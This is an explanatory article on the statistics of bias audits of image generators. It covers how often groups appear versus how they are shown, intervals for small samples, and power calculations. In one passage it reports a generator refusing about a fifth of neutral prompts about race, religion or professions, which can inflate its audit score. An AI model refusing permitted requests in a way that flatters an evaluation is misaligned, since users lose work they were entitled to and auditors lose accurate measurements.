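# Under-represented groups in AI-generated images and the validity of bias audits

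## What a bias audit of an image generator claims to measure

A text-to-image generator is a computer model that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Most current generators start from random noise and refine it step by step into an image that fits the words. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt with a new seed gives a new picture. The prompt "a person" doesn't specify age, sex, race or clothing, so the generator fills them in from patterns it learned in training. The results are often lopsided, with most of the people being young adults, for instance, and in many generators most being white.

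A bias audit is a planned test of whether a generator treats social groups differently. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) surveys audits and remedies from 2022 to 2025. It cites user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how common a group is in the real world, which is one reason it matters how a generator depicts "a person".

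### How an audit runs

An auditor chooses prompts, generates many images, labels the people in them and compares the labels with some standard. Each step involves assumptions, and a small audit, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026), illustrates most of them.

Balestri tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four neutral prompts, which named no age, race, gender or nationality: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". The choice assumes that these wordings resemble what users type. It also assumes that they are interchangeable, which was false for the OpenAI model, where "a human being" produced men in 99.2% of images and "someone" in 27.5%. An auditor who had used only one of these two phrases would have reported either an almost wholly male default or a largely female one, because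 an audit measures a model's output for particular prompts.

He ran every prompt 400 times on each model, 3,200 images in all, with default settings and no fixed seeds. The assumption is that the images are independent draws from one stable source. If an auditor reused one seed, a generator could return the same picture 400 times, which would give no more information than a single image. Reports are not always clear about seeds. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) produced 56,000 faces with eight generators for *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* They state in one place that they fixed the seed at 1024 and in another that they fixed none. Perhaps 1024 only started a sequence of different seeds, but a reader who wants to repeat the work has to guess. Sample sizes also vary widely. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues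 (2026) list nine earlier audits, which range from 6 images per prompt for 1,016 prompts to 10,000 images per prompt for 40 prompts.

Audits usually label images with an attribute classifier, software that assigns a perceived age, race or gender to a face. A generated face does not belong to a real person, so there is no true age or race to check the label against, and Balestri treats his labels as consistent stand-ins rather than as truth. Human labellers can also disagree. When two members of Mucher's team labelled the same 300 images by race, their kappa was 0.786, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their average agreement with the AI model that labelled the full set was 0.715.

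The labelling step can also exclude some kinds of image unintentionally. Wei and colleagues discarded every picture in which their software found no face and generated a replacement. They discarded pictures most often under the prompt for a fearful person, because several generators produced people hiding their faces behind both hands. The final sample therefore represents only the generators' images with detectable faces, and the discarded pictures were presumably among the more fearful ones.

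Finally, the auditor compares the group shares in the output with a reference distribution, which may be equal shares for all groups, census figures, or the generator's own output under a different prompt. Many auditors summarise the comparison in a single number such as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The choice of reference is a value judgement, and Smith and colleagues found that researchers mostly do not defend it. Mucher and colleagues decline to choose a reference, noting that five per cent of lawyers in the United States are Black and that a school district might want pictures of lawyers to match that figure or to improve on it.

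The choice of reference population can change the result. The Western generators produce far too many white faces compared with the world's population, of which Wei and colleagues count about 11% as white, but the excess is smaller compared with the populations of the United States and Europe. The generators produce too many young adults by either comparison.

### Share and depiction

Auditors can use the labelled images to measure two things, a group's share and its depiction. Share is how often the group appears, written P(G=g), the probability that the person shown belongs to group g. Depiction is how the group looks when it appears, written P(Y=y | G=g), the probability that an image of group g has some feature y, such as a sad expression, a shabby room or a blurred face.

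The literature makes this distinction under several names. Smith and colleagues separate representation bias from stereotyping bias. Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, separate "who is shown" from "how they are portrayed". *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), a study of photo-tagging software, treats erasing a group and stereotyping it as different harms. The tools, though, tend to measure share. Of the 38 methods for measuring gender bias that Luna and colleagues catalogue, 28 begin by predicting the gender of the person in the image, and most of those then compare proportions.

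An audit of N images gives much more evidence about how often an under-represented group appears than about how that group looks. All N images are observations of who appears, since a picture of a young man is also a picture that does not show an old woman. Only the images of group g are evidence of how group g looks, and there are about N × P(G=g) of them, where P(G=g) is the probability that an image shows group g.

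In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 images of "a person", four show someone old, and three of those four look sad. Of the other 996, 100 look sad. The estimated share of old people, 0.4%, is based on all 1,000 images, but the estimated chance that an old person looks sad, 75%, is based on only four. Generating another 1,000 images would add roughly four more of old people.

Published audits also have this small-sample problem. Mucher and colleagues generated 15,000 images with Google's Imagen 4 Fast and reported that the darker-skinned faces resembled one another more than the lighter-skinned ones did. By their own count, the figure for the darkest band is based on only 40 faces.

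It is easy to take one conditional probability for the other. Wei and colleagues asked for "a sad person", "an angry person" and so on, and counted who appeared. That measures P(G=g | Y=y), the chance of a group given an emotion. Suppose 30% of a generator's angry people are old. It does not follow that 30% of its old people are angry. To get from one to the other an auditor needs Bayes' rule:

P(Y=y | G=g) = P(G=g | Y=y) × P(Y=y) / P(G=g)

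The term P(Y=y) is how often the generator produces an angry face without being asked, so it can't be measured with a prompt that specifies anger. The denominator is the group's share, which is tiny in the cases that matter here. Wei and colleagues are clear that they measured which groups the emotion words bring up. They also examined a question about depiction, which was how attractive each group looks under the angry prompt compared with the neutral one. For that question, they had to leave out everyone over 60 because too few had appeared for any estimate, and they could compare men and women on only four of their eight generators because the others had produced too few women.

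The design of an audit sometimes determines which question it can answer. Mucher and colleagues ended every prompt with instructions for an identity photograph, including "neutral expression, clean background". This made faces easier to classify by race and skin colour, but it also meant the audit could not test whether the generator tends to give some groups sad faces or poor surroundings.

### Validity and reliability

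The professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which Shepard (2016) discusses, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a proposed interpretation of test scores. By this definition, the same measurement can be valid for one conclusion and not for another. For example, the invented audit supports the conclusion that the generator rarely shows old people, but gives very little support to the conclusion that it shows them as sad.

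*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these ideas from the social sciences to computer systems. It distinguishes a construct, the thing one wants to know about, from its operationalization, the thing one records. One of its examples is software that American courts use to predict reoffending. The software's makers wanted to predict crime but measured arrests, which miss undetected crimes and include false arrests. In an image audit, the construct might be "portrays old people as unhappy", and the operationalization might be the fraction of faces labelled "old" that a second piece of software labels "sad".

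A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives much the same answer. Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected teacher in New York whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Scores like that are unreliable, whatever they were meant to measure. A measurement can also be reliable but wrong, as when software mistakes wrinkles for sadness on every run.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models as judges, links random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity. Collecting more data reduces only the random errors. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with height. Readings from a sound ruler scatter around the true value, so their average gets closer to it as readings accumulate. On dating websites, men exaggerate their height more often than women and by more, and this distortion would remain even with a million profiles.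 In an image audit, more images make the estimate more stable but don't correct the classifier's systematic errors.

Scarcity can even make an audit look more trustworthy than it is. A generator that almost never shows old people will give nearly the same overall results each time, but those results don't show how it portrays old people. Jacobs and Wallach also treat validity as a matter of degree and as something an auditor argues for.

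### The argument from scarcity

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that institutions write a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each consequential claim. Below is a similar account of the case against using neutral prompts to infer how an image generator depicts groups.

1. A claim about how a generator depicts a group needs images of that group.
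2. Neutral prompts yield few images of some groups, or none.
3. When the images are few, the resulting estimate is imprecise, labelling errors can make up much of it, or an average over all images hides it.
4. So an audit that uses only neutral prompts does not support claims about how the generator depicts those groups.

The conclusion leaves two claims unsupported, that the generator demeans old people and that it treats all ages alike. A provider that wants to publish a favorable result is probably more tempted to make the second claim.

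An auditor can get around Premise 1 by extrapolating, even though the premise looks undeniable. If sad faces became steadily more common between images of people in their twenties and images of people in their fifties, an auditor might extend the trend to people in their seventies. That inference is legitimate, but it assumes that the trend continues in old faces, and no image in the sample tests this. Premise 2 holds only for particular generators and prompts. It is false for groups that appear often, and an auditor can avoid it for other groups by naming the group in the prompt, but the audit then studies what the generator does when someone asks for that group.

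The argument depends most on premise 3, and the invented audit illustrates each part of it. Three of the four old faces were sad, so relabelling one of those three as not sad lowers the estimate from 75% to 50%. If the classifier mistakes one younger face in a hundred for an old one, about ten younger people join the four old ones and make up most of the "old" sample. If the auditor reports only the rate of sad faces over all 1,000 images, the figure is 10.3%. It would have been 10.4% if all four old people had looked sad, and 10.0% if none had. The larger the difference the auditor hopes to detect, the fewer images the audit needs.

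### Is absence itself the finding?

One reply is that if a generator hardly ever shows old people, that rarity is itself the bias, so an auditor who finds none among 1,000 images has a result to report.

This is right for share. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) lists the absence of representation as a separate harm, alongside unequal associations and demeaning portrayals. Suppose the number of old people in the invented audit fell from four to zero, and the auditor's reference distribution put old people at 14% of the population. A generator that matched the reference would have produced about 140 old people out of 1,000, so a count of zero would be very strong evidence of absence.

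The result still depends on the reference. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which is about language systems, argues that establishing an erasure requires an alternative to compare the output with and a reason why that alternative is better. Nobody faults a generator for leaving old people out of pictures of a primary-school class, so an auditor who faults it for leaving them out of pictures of "a person" has to explain why the two prompts differ. That is not hard, but it requires an argument about what the prompt ought to yield, which the auditor cannot get from the images.

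The reply fails for depiction. Two generators, A and B, might both return 1,000 younger adults for "a person", while for "an old person" A produces a sad face nine times in ten and B one time in ten. Auditing them with the neutral prompt would not reveal this difference. P(Y=y | G=g) is also undefined under that prompt, because it is the probability of "old and sad" divided by the probability of "old", which is zero if the generator never shows an old person.

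How a generator depicts a group matters even if the group appears only when a user asks for it. The harm of absence is itself partly a matter of depiction. Engelmann and Susser describe two forms of this harm. A system may leave a group out altogether, or it may show the group with the symbols of a dominant one, so that what is distinctive about it disappears. Counting people can detect only the first form. To see whether a generator gives every old woman the skin and clothes of a thirty-year-old, or every Nigerian wedding a white dress, someone has to look at pictures of old women and Nigerian weddings.

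The gap has practical consequences. Suppose the provider of generator A accepts the audit's finding that old people are missing and retrains the model until they make up 14% of its output, without changing how it shows them. Their share now matches the reference, but about 126 of every 1,000 pictures of "a person" show somebody old and sad.

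## How rarely current generators show some groups

Premise 2 of the argument from scarcity, that neutral prompts yield few or no images of some groups, can be checked by counting. Balestri (2026) audited two commercial generators, and Wei and colleagues (2026) audited eight that anyone can download. Between them, they labelled 11,200 images made with neutral prompts, and some very large parts of the world's population hardly appear in those images.

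### Two commercial generators

Balestri generated 3,200 images with the versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 that were current on 28 January 2026. DeepFace, a software library for analysing faces, detected a face in every image and assigned it a perceived race.

| Perceived race | GPT Image (1,600 images) | Gemini (1,600 images) | Both (3,200 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,550 (96.9%) | 1,535 (95.9%) | 3,085 (96.4%) |
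| Latino or Hispanic | 6 (0.4%) | 42 (2.6%) | 48 (1.5%) |
| Black | 38 (2.4%) | 0 | 38 (1.2%) |
| Middle Eastern | 0 | 23 (1.4%) | 23 (0.7%) |
| Asian | 6 (0.4%) | 0 | 6 (0.2%) |

All 38 Black faces and all six Asian faces came from GPT Image, and all 23 Middle Eastern faces came from Gemini, so the last column does not describe either generator. Finding no Black faces in 1,600 images does not prove that Gemini would never produce one for these prompts, but it leaves an auditor with no pictures of Black people to study.

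Balestri also measured skin colour directly, after correcting for the lighting in each image. He sorted the faces on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). His percentages imply that about 33 Gemini images and no GPT Image ones fell in types V and VI. DeepFace's labels give the opposite pattern, with 38 Black faces from GPT Image and none from Gemini. By either measure, dark-skinned people are rare, at under 3% of each generator's output.

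Here, a group is rare if neutral prompts produce too few images of it in the auditor's sample to measure how it is depicted. A rare group need not be a minority in the population. Women made up 93.7% of the people in Gemini's images. The prompt "someone" produced two men in 400 images, and "a person" produced four. In GPT Image's output, 70.6% of the people were men overall, but the 400 images for "a human being" included only three women.

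The people were also young, with an average estimated age of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT Image. Averages for individual prompts ranged from 24.1 to 33.7. Balestri writes that neither children nor elderly people appeared with any significant frequency, but he gives averages rather than counts by age group. An average alone can't confirm this, since a sample in which 90% of people are 28 and 10% are 65 also averages 31.7.

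His significance test allows a better estimate. The test statistic, 42.35, is the difference between the two averages (5.2 years) divided by its standard error, so the standard error is about 0.123 years. With 1,600 images per generator, that implies a typical spread around each average of

0.123 × √(1600 / 2) ≈ 3.5 years.

Because the labelled ages vary so little, people labelled 60 or over can't make up more than about 3% of either generator's output, and probably make up far less. But when Wei and colleagues tested DeepFace, it put only 37% of generated faces in the right age band, so a human viewer might see a wider range of ages than the labels indicate.

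### Eight downloadable generators

Wei and colleagues chose eight generators released between 2023 and 2025, four from Western developers (FLUX-Schnell, Proteus, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and SANA) and four from Chinese ones (Hunyuan-DiT, Qwen-Image, Kolors and Wan2.1). Most of the faces came from the emotion prompts, but 8,000 (1,000 per generator) came from the neutral prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing". The FairFace classifier labelled all 56,000 faces.

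In six of the eight generators, people aged 20 to 39 make up more than 80% of the neutral images. Across all eight combined, that age group makes up 80.3%, teenagers 11.6%, people aged 40 to 59 7.5%, people aged 60 and over 0.5%, and children under ten 0.1%. Most of the teenagers come from SANA, where white girls aged 10 to 19 account for over 60% of the output.

The 0.5% amounts to 41 people aged 60 or over in 8,000 images. According to the study's appendix, eight of them were women, seven from Kolors and one from FLUX. The other six generators produced no old women. At the overall rate of one in 1,000, an auditor who needed pictures of 100 old women would have to generate about 100,000 images.

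The same software can produce older people. When the prompt asked for "an angry person", the share of people aged 60 and over rose to 5.5%. The scarcity therefore reflects the generator's default when the prompt leaves age open. Prompts that name an occupation also produce more people who look older, though unevenly between men and women. In *The Digital Mirror* (2025), a study of professionals in images from the commercial generators DALL·E 3 and Ideogram, 29.8% of men and 15.6% of women showed signs of ageing. Four of the 192 women had greying hair.

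Generators differ greatly in which racial groups they rarely show. White people make up 49% of the pooled images, but over 80% in Proteus, SANA and Kolors, while about 90% of the people Hunyuan generates are Asian. Black people make up less than 1% of the output in those four generators and between 8.8% and 20.1% in the other four. Wei and colleagues found no systematic difference between the Western and the Chinese generators, but with only four of each, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

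How rarely a group appears can also depend on the language of the prompt, so a result measured in one language may not hold in another. Kolors produced 46.2% women for the English prompt and 0.3% for its Chinese translation, although both wordings are equally gender-neutral. The other three Chinese generators showed no such drop. *BAFIS* (2026), an audit of occupational images, found a preference for white faces in every model it tested, and the preference was stronger with German prompts than with English ones.

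### Combinations of attributes

Auditors call a combination of attributes, such as old, female and Black, a cell. Wei and colleagues merged some finer categories to get 24 cells, combining two genders, four racial categories and three age groups. A generator that spread 1,000 images evenly would put about 42 in each cell, but on average 16.5 of the 24 cells held fewer than ten. FLUX had the fewest such cells, with 11, and Proteus and SANA had the most, with 20 each. When the researchers averaged the generators by region, five cells, all of people under 40, held about four-fifths of the images in each region.

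Eight of the 24 cells each hold less than 0.1% of the images on average. Seven of these are cells of old people, and the eighth is middle-aged Black women. The seven include old white women, even though white faces are common overall, as well as old Black and old Asian women. Old white men are the only old group not among them, and by subtraction they account for 19 of the 41. The cell for old Black women was empty in all eight generators.

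Wei and colleagues give most attention to a different group, young Black women, defined as those under 40. Their population baseline for this group is 5.27%, but the average across the eight generators is 1.3%, and four generators produced none. More than half of the young Black women, 64 of 106, came from one generator, Wan2.1. Wei and colleagues write that no generator reaches the baseline, but their table gives Wan2.1 a share of 6.4%.

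The 5.27% baseline is a rough estimate. The researchers multiplied the world shares of people under 40 (62.7%), women (49.7%) and Black people (16.9%), which assumes that age and race are unrelated. But most of the people they count as Black live in Sub-Saharan Africa, whose population is much younger than the world's, so the real share of young Black women must be higher than 5.27% and the shortfall larger.

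They chose young Black women because an audit of single attributes could overlook this group. Young people are common in these images, and women are common in those from several generators. Counting age, gender and race separately gives three totals but doesn't show how they overlap. FLUX's 1,000 faces included 785 people under 40, 360 women and 88 Black people. From those totals alone, the number of young Black women could be anywhere from 0 to 88.

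A natural benchmark is the number to expect if the three attributes were independent, so that being Black made a face neither more nor less likely to be young or female. For FLUX that is

0.785 × 0.360 × 0.088 = 0.0249,

or about 25 images in 1,000. The actual count was 19. The same calculation for all eight generators gives the following.

| Generator | Under 40 | Female | Black | Young Black women expected in 1,000 | Observed |
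|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 78.5% | 36.0% | 8.8% | 25 | 19 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 97.4% | 17.2% | 13.9% | 23 | 6 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.1% | 12.7% | 20.1% | 21 | 17 |
| Wan2.1 | 98.1% | 47.2% | 20.0% | 93 | 64 |
| Kolors | 93.0% | 46.2% | 0.3% | 1 | 0 |
| Hunyuan | 94.9% | 82.2% | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |
| Proteus | 91.6% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0 | 0 |
| SANA | 100.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0 | 0 |

The four generators that show no young Black women show almost no Black people at all, so a simple count by race would have revealed the problem.

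Most of FLUX's shortfall in images of young Black women follows from how rarely it shows women and Black people overall. Relative to the world baseline, FLUX shows young people 1.25 times as often, women 0.72 times as often and Black people 0.52 times as often. If these attributes were independent, the three factors would multiply to give young Black women 0.47 times their baseline rate, or 25 images. FLUX produced only 19, which lowers the ratio to 0.36.

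That last gap is only weak evidence for Wei and colleagues' claim that FLUX suppresses the combination itself, because a count with an expected value of 25 commonly varies by about five between samples. The same is true of Qwen-Image. The evidence is much stronger for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which produced six images of young Black women when its own totals predict 23, a gap that chance would very rarely produce. Wan2.1 also has a clear gap, with 64 images against a predicted 93, even though its share exceeds the world baseline and the researchers cite it as proof that more balanced output is achievable. An auditor can find gaps like these only by counting the combination itself.

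### Nationality

An auditor can't count Germans or Nigerians the way a classifier counts perceived ages, because a face doesn't show nationality. Researchers have instead asked which country a generator's images resemble when the prompt doesn't name one.

In an early user study, *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) used DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of ten common things, including a house, a road, a wedding and a kitchen. They asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate how well each picture reflected their own surroundings, on a scale from 1 to 5. For prompts that didn't include a country, the United States scored highest at 3.35, followed by India at 3.23 and Canada at 2.82. Greece and Japan scored lowest, at just under 2.

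These scores measure resemblance, so they do not add up to shares. One picture of a suburban house can score highly for both Ohio and Ontario. The scores also concern objects and scenes, with people present only incidentally. The researchers approached residents of 88 countries but got enough replies from only 27, and South Africa was the only African country among them.

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) examined the same question in five newer open models, including Qwen-Image and a version of FLUX, using prompts for objects and for people such as farmers, chefs and brides. The researchers generated images for China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States, and another set without naming a country. They converted each image into a list of numbers that summarises its content, grouped similar images into clusters, and compared how each country's images were spread over the clusters.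 The images generated without a named country were closest to the American ones, with a similarity of 0.892. The similarity between the Chinese and Korean images was 0.888, and between the Kenyan and Nigerian images it was 0.864.

This is good evidence that the default is far from Kenya or Korea, but weaker evidence that it is specifically American, because the United States was the only Western country in the set. A default that looked equally Canadian or German would have given the same result. The comparison is also with each model's own depiction of America, which may not look much like the real country.

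### Generators released since January 2026

GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image have successors, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. Researchers have begun to audit these newer models, but mostly not for how often they show each group. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 systems, including both successors and Midjourney v8. They mainly studied how attractive the faces look, and for most images they named the group in the prompt, so those images can't show how often a generator would produce Nigerian women or Korean men when the prompt doesn't name a group.

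*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) used 1,831 neutral prompts and had a vision-language model score the images for stereotyping from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49, the highest of four generators and above the older Stable Diffusion 3 at 3.22. It also followed its prompts best, so following prompts more closely did not come with less stereotyped defaults. Nano Banana 2 scored 3.16 but returned no image for 21.2% of the requests, mostly those about race, religion or professions. Such refusals can make a generator's score look better than it should if the refused prompts would have produced its most stereotyped images.

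*Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026), a study of GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4, comes closest to giving the share of images that show each group. Images of several people, such as a software team, usually showed a mix of skin tones, and GPT Image 2 had no significant bias toward men in them. Images of one engineer were less diverse. The generators' developers may have made group images more varied without much changing how a single person is shown by default. If so, an audit that prompts for "a group of people" could find most racial groups well represented even though the generator shows the same kind of person in nearly every image of "a person".

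None of this provides an equivalent of Balestri's race table for the new models. Stereotyping scores and team pictures can't show whether GPT Image 2 produces more or fewer white people for the prompt "a person" than its predecessor did.

### Why some groups are scarce

The first cause is the training data. Generators learn from images and captions collected from the web. Wei and colleagues note that people from rich Western countries are heavily over-represented there, and they link the surplus of young adults to a commercial visual culture that favours youth. Results from Basu and colleagues suggest a simple explanation may be that countries with more people supply more pictures. In their study, countries' scores rose with population (a correlation of 0.64) and had no relation to income per person (−0.03), though the sample included few poor countries.

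Generators also exaggerate the imbalance in their training data. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which women appeared in 25% of the training images for "engineer" but in only about 10% of the generated ones. They describe this as a sharpening of the distribution, in which the model defaults to the most probable kind of person. The loss of variety extends beyond people. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) compared real photographs of things in particular countries with generated images of the same things and found the real ones to be 2.7 times as diverse on average.

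A setting called guidance can sharpen the distribution further. At each step of turning noise into a picture, many generators make two predictions, one with the prompt and one without it, and then push the image further in the direction that the prompt suggests. A number w sets how hard they push. Higher values make the image match the words more closely, at the cost of variety. In an idealised form, the probability of producing image x for prompt c becomes proportional to

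P(x | c) × P(c | x)^(w − 1),

where P(c | x) is how well the model thinks the words fit the image. At w = 1 the second factor disappears and the generator samples from what it learned.

Suppose a model has learned to show light-skinned people in 90% of images of "a person", and that it rates the words "a person" as 1.2 times as good a fit for a light-skinned face as for a dark-skinned one. With w = 7, that ratio is raised to the sixth power, which gives about 3. The odds of showing a light-skinned person rise from 9 to 1 to about 27 to 1, and the share of dark-skinned people falls from 10% to under 4%. These numbers are invented, but Balestri cites work by Wolfe and Caliskan that found a preference of this kind in CLIP, a model that many generators use to interpret prompts. CLIP applied the label "person" more readily to white and male faces.

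In some newer generators, a language model reads the user's prompt before the image is generated, together with standing instructions from the developer, called a system prompt. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), researchers decoded the text from this step and found demographic assumptions that the user had not made, which correlated with the biases in the finished images. SANA uses such a step, and its thousand neutral faces included no one over 40 and no Black people, but nobody has shown that its instructions caused that result. Wei and colleagues could not separate the causes for most of the generators in their study, because doing so requires details of the training process that the developers do not disclose.

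## What can be concluded from a few images, or from none

The 1,600 images that Balestri generated with GPT Image 1.5 included 38 Black faces, six Asian faces and no Middle Eastern ones. An auditor who wants to know how often people in each group smile can estimate this roughly for the Black faces but hardly at all for the Asian ones. With no Middle Eastern faces, the auditor can only put an upper limit on how often that group appears.

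### Intervals for small groups

If half of the 38 Black faces smile, the generator's true rate may still not be 50%, because another 38 faces would probably give a different count. The true rate is the one the auditor would find after an unlimited number of images. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated audits, produces ranges containing the true rate about 95% of the time.

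The simplest range is the observed rate p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error for n images is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). This fails for small groups. If all six Asian faces smiled, p̂ would be 1 and the standard error would be 0, so the range would run from 100% to 100%, even though six images are too few to establish the rate exactly.

The Wilson interval avoids the problem by taking the standard error from the true rate instead of the observed one. It contains every true rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

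[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For six smiles out of six, the interval runs from 61% to 100%. When exactly half the faces have the feature, the formula shortens to

50% ± z / (2√(n + z²)).

For the 38 Black faces, that is 1.96 / (2 × √41.84), or about 15 points either way. The table shows the results of the same formulas for each group.

| Group | Images | Interval for the group's share | Interval for smiling, if half smile |
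|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,550 | 95.9% to 97.6% | 47.5% to 52.5% |
| Black | 38 | 1.7% to 3.2% | 35% to 65% |
| Asian | 6 | 0.2% to 0.8% | 19% to 81% |

The auditor knows the share of Black people to within a percentage point, but their smiling rate could be anywhere in a 30-point range. For Asian people, the data are consistent with a generator that shows anywhere from one in five to four in five of them smiling.

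These intervals assume that the images are independent draws from one stable source. Balestri combined the images from four prompts and doesn't report race by prompt, though he writes that the racial pattern was stable across them. If most of the 38 Black faces came from a single prompt, they would mainly be evidence about that prompt, and the uncertainty about the other three would be larger than the intervals indicate.

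### No images at all

A count of zero still limits the group's share. If the true share is p, one image misses the group with probability 1 − p, and n independent images all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with seeing nobody:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a group appears in none of n images, the 95% upper confidence limit on its share of the model's output is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. GPT Image produced no Middle Eastern faces in 1,600 images, so the limit for that group is about 0.19%. For a group missing from 1,000 images, it is 0.3%.

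Wei and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from finding no images of a group. Four of their eight generators produced no young Black women in 1,000 neutral images. They write that these generators assign the group a probability of 0%, and that the result reflects complete absence "rather than measurement noise".

Chance can't explain the gap between these zeros and the population. At the researchers' baseline of 5.27%, 1,000 images would include about 53 young Black women, and the probability of seeing none would be 0.9473^1000, which is less than one in a billion billion. But finding none in 1,000 images doesn't prove that a generator never produces them. If one of these generators made a million pictures of people, as many as 3,000 could show young Black women without contradicting the audit.

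The zeros also don't show that the generators suppress young Black women in particular, since these four produced hardly any Black people. Proteus produced the most, with nine. Even if Black faces were as likely as others to be young women, there would be a 78% chance that none of the nine would be a young woman.

None of the eight generators produced an old Black woman, so the same limit applies to this group. Across all 8,000 images, the group's average share is probably below 0.04%, but the limit for any single generator is still 0.3%.

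Wei and colleagues calculate many of their intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing images and measures how much the result varies. This fails when a group is absent. If a set contains no old Black women, neither does any resample, so the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. The bootstrap is also unreliable when the count is very small. When Kolors was prompted in Chinese, three of its 1,000 faces were women, and the bootstrap interval runs from 0.00% to 0.70%. That interval includes zero, although the true rate can't be zero if the labels are right. The Wilson interval, which runs from 0.1% to 0.9%, excludes it.

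### The power to detect a difference

Most auditors want to compare groups. A significance test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups' true rates were equal. By convention, the result is significant if that probability is below 5%. Power is the probability of getting a significant result when a true difference of a given size exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

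Suppose half of the white faces smile. With 1,550 of them, the auditor can treat that rate as known. If the true rate for a rare group is p₁ and the comparison rate is p₀, the number of rare-group images needed for 80% power is approximately

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a rise from 50% to 60%, the auditor needs

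n = (0.980 + 0.412)² / 0.10² ≈ 194 images of the rare group.

Black people made up 2.4% of GPT Image's output, so collecting 194 images of them would require about 8,200 neutral images. Asian people made up 0.375%, so collecting the same number would require about 51,700. A larger white sample wouldn't reduce these totals, because the calculation already treats the white rate as exact. Comparing two rare groups with each other would require about 388 images of each, which for Asian people means over 100,000 neutral images.

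With 38 Black faces, the auditor has about a one-in-five chance of detecting the ten-point rise. With six Asian faces, the result is significant only if all six smile or none do, since five out of six happens too often by chance. If the true rate is 60%, the chance of a significant result is 0.6⁶ + 0.4⁶, or 5.1%. If the true rate is 50% and the groups don't differ, it is 3.1%. The test will therefore almost always find no significant difference, whether or not one exists.

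Simulations show the same dependence on group size. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a study of fairness in prediction models, planted a 15-percentage-point gap in its data. Its method detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the affected group had five members and in about 95% when the group had 120.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equal treatment

If the true rates are 50% and 60%, an auditor who compares the 38 Black faces with the white ones still has about an 80% chance of finding no significant difference. It would therefore be a mistake to report that result as evidence that the generator treats both groups alike. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends describing such a group as unresolved.

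Wei and colleagues make a version of this mistake when they compare generators by region. On gender, the average total variation distance from the world population is about 0.35 for the four Western generators and about 0.19 for the four Chinese ones. To test whether the regions differ, the researchers listed all 70 ways of dividing the eight generators into two groups of four. Because 20% of these divisions gave a difference at least as large as the actual one, they concluded that the two regions were "statistically indistinguishable" in their degree of bias. But each division has a mirror image with the same difference, so the smallest possible result is 2 in 70, or 2.9%, and the next smallest is 4 in 70, or 5.7%. The test could have been significant at the 5% level only if the actual division had been the most extreme one, so the gap of nearly two to one may still be real.

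Small samples cause the same problem outside image generation. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict medical risk, tested 15 ways of dividing patients into groups. For 12 of them, there was too little data to reliably detect a gap as large as the one observed. The researchers conclude that their audit can't distinguish between there being no disparity and the audit being unable to detect one.

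A non-significant result can support a claim of near-equality if the interval around it is narrow. Wan2.1 produced 47.2% women, which does not differ significantly from the world's 49.7%. The interval runs from about 44% to 50%, so a large gender imbalance under that prompt is very unlikely. The auditor has to choose in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then check that the whole interval falls within that margin. For smiling, an auditor would need about 263 images of the rare group to have an 80% chance of showing equality within ten percentage points when both true rates are 50%. A provider that wants to claim equal treatment needs about a third more images than a critic who wants to prove a ten-point difference.

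### Why the extreme results come from small groups

Small groups also produce the most alarming and most reassuring figures in an audit because their estimates vary more. Suppose a generator shows half of every group smiling. In 22% of audits, a group of six images will have an observed smiling rate of at least 83% or at most 17%. With 38 images, a result that extreme happens in about one in 40,000 audits.

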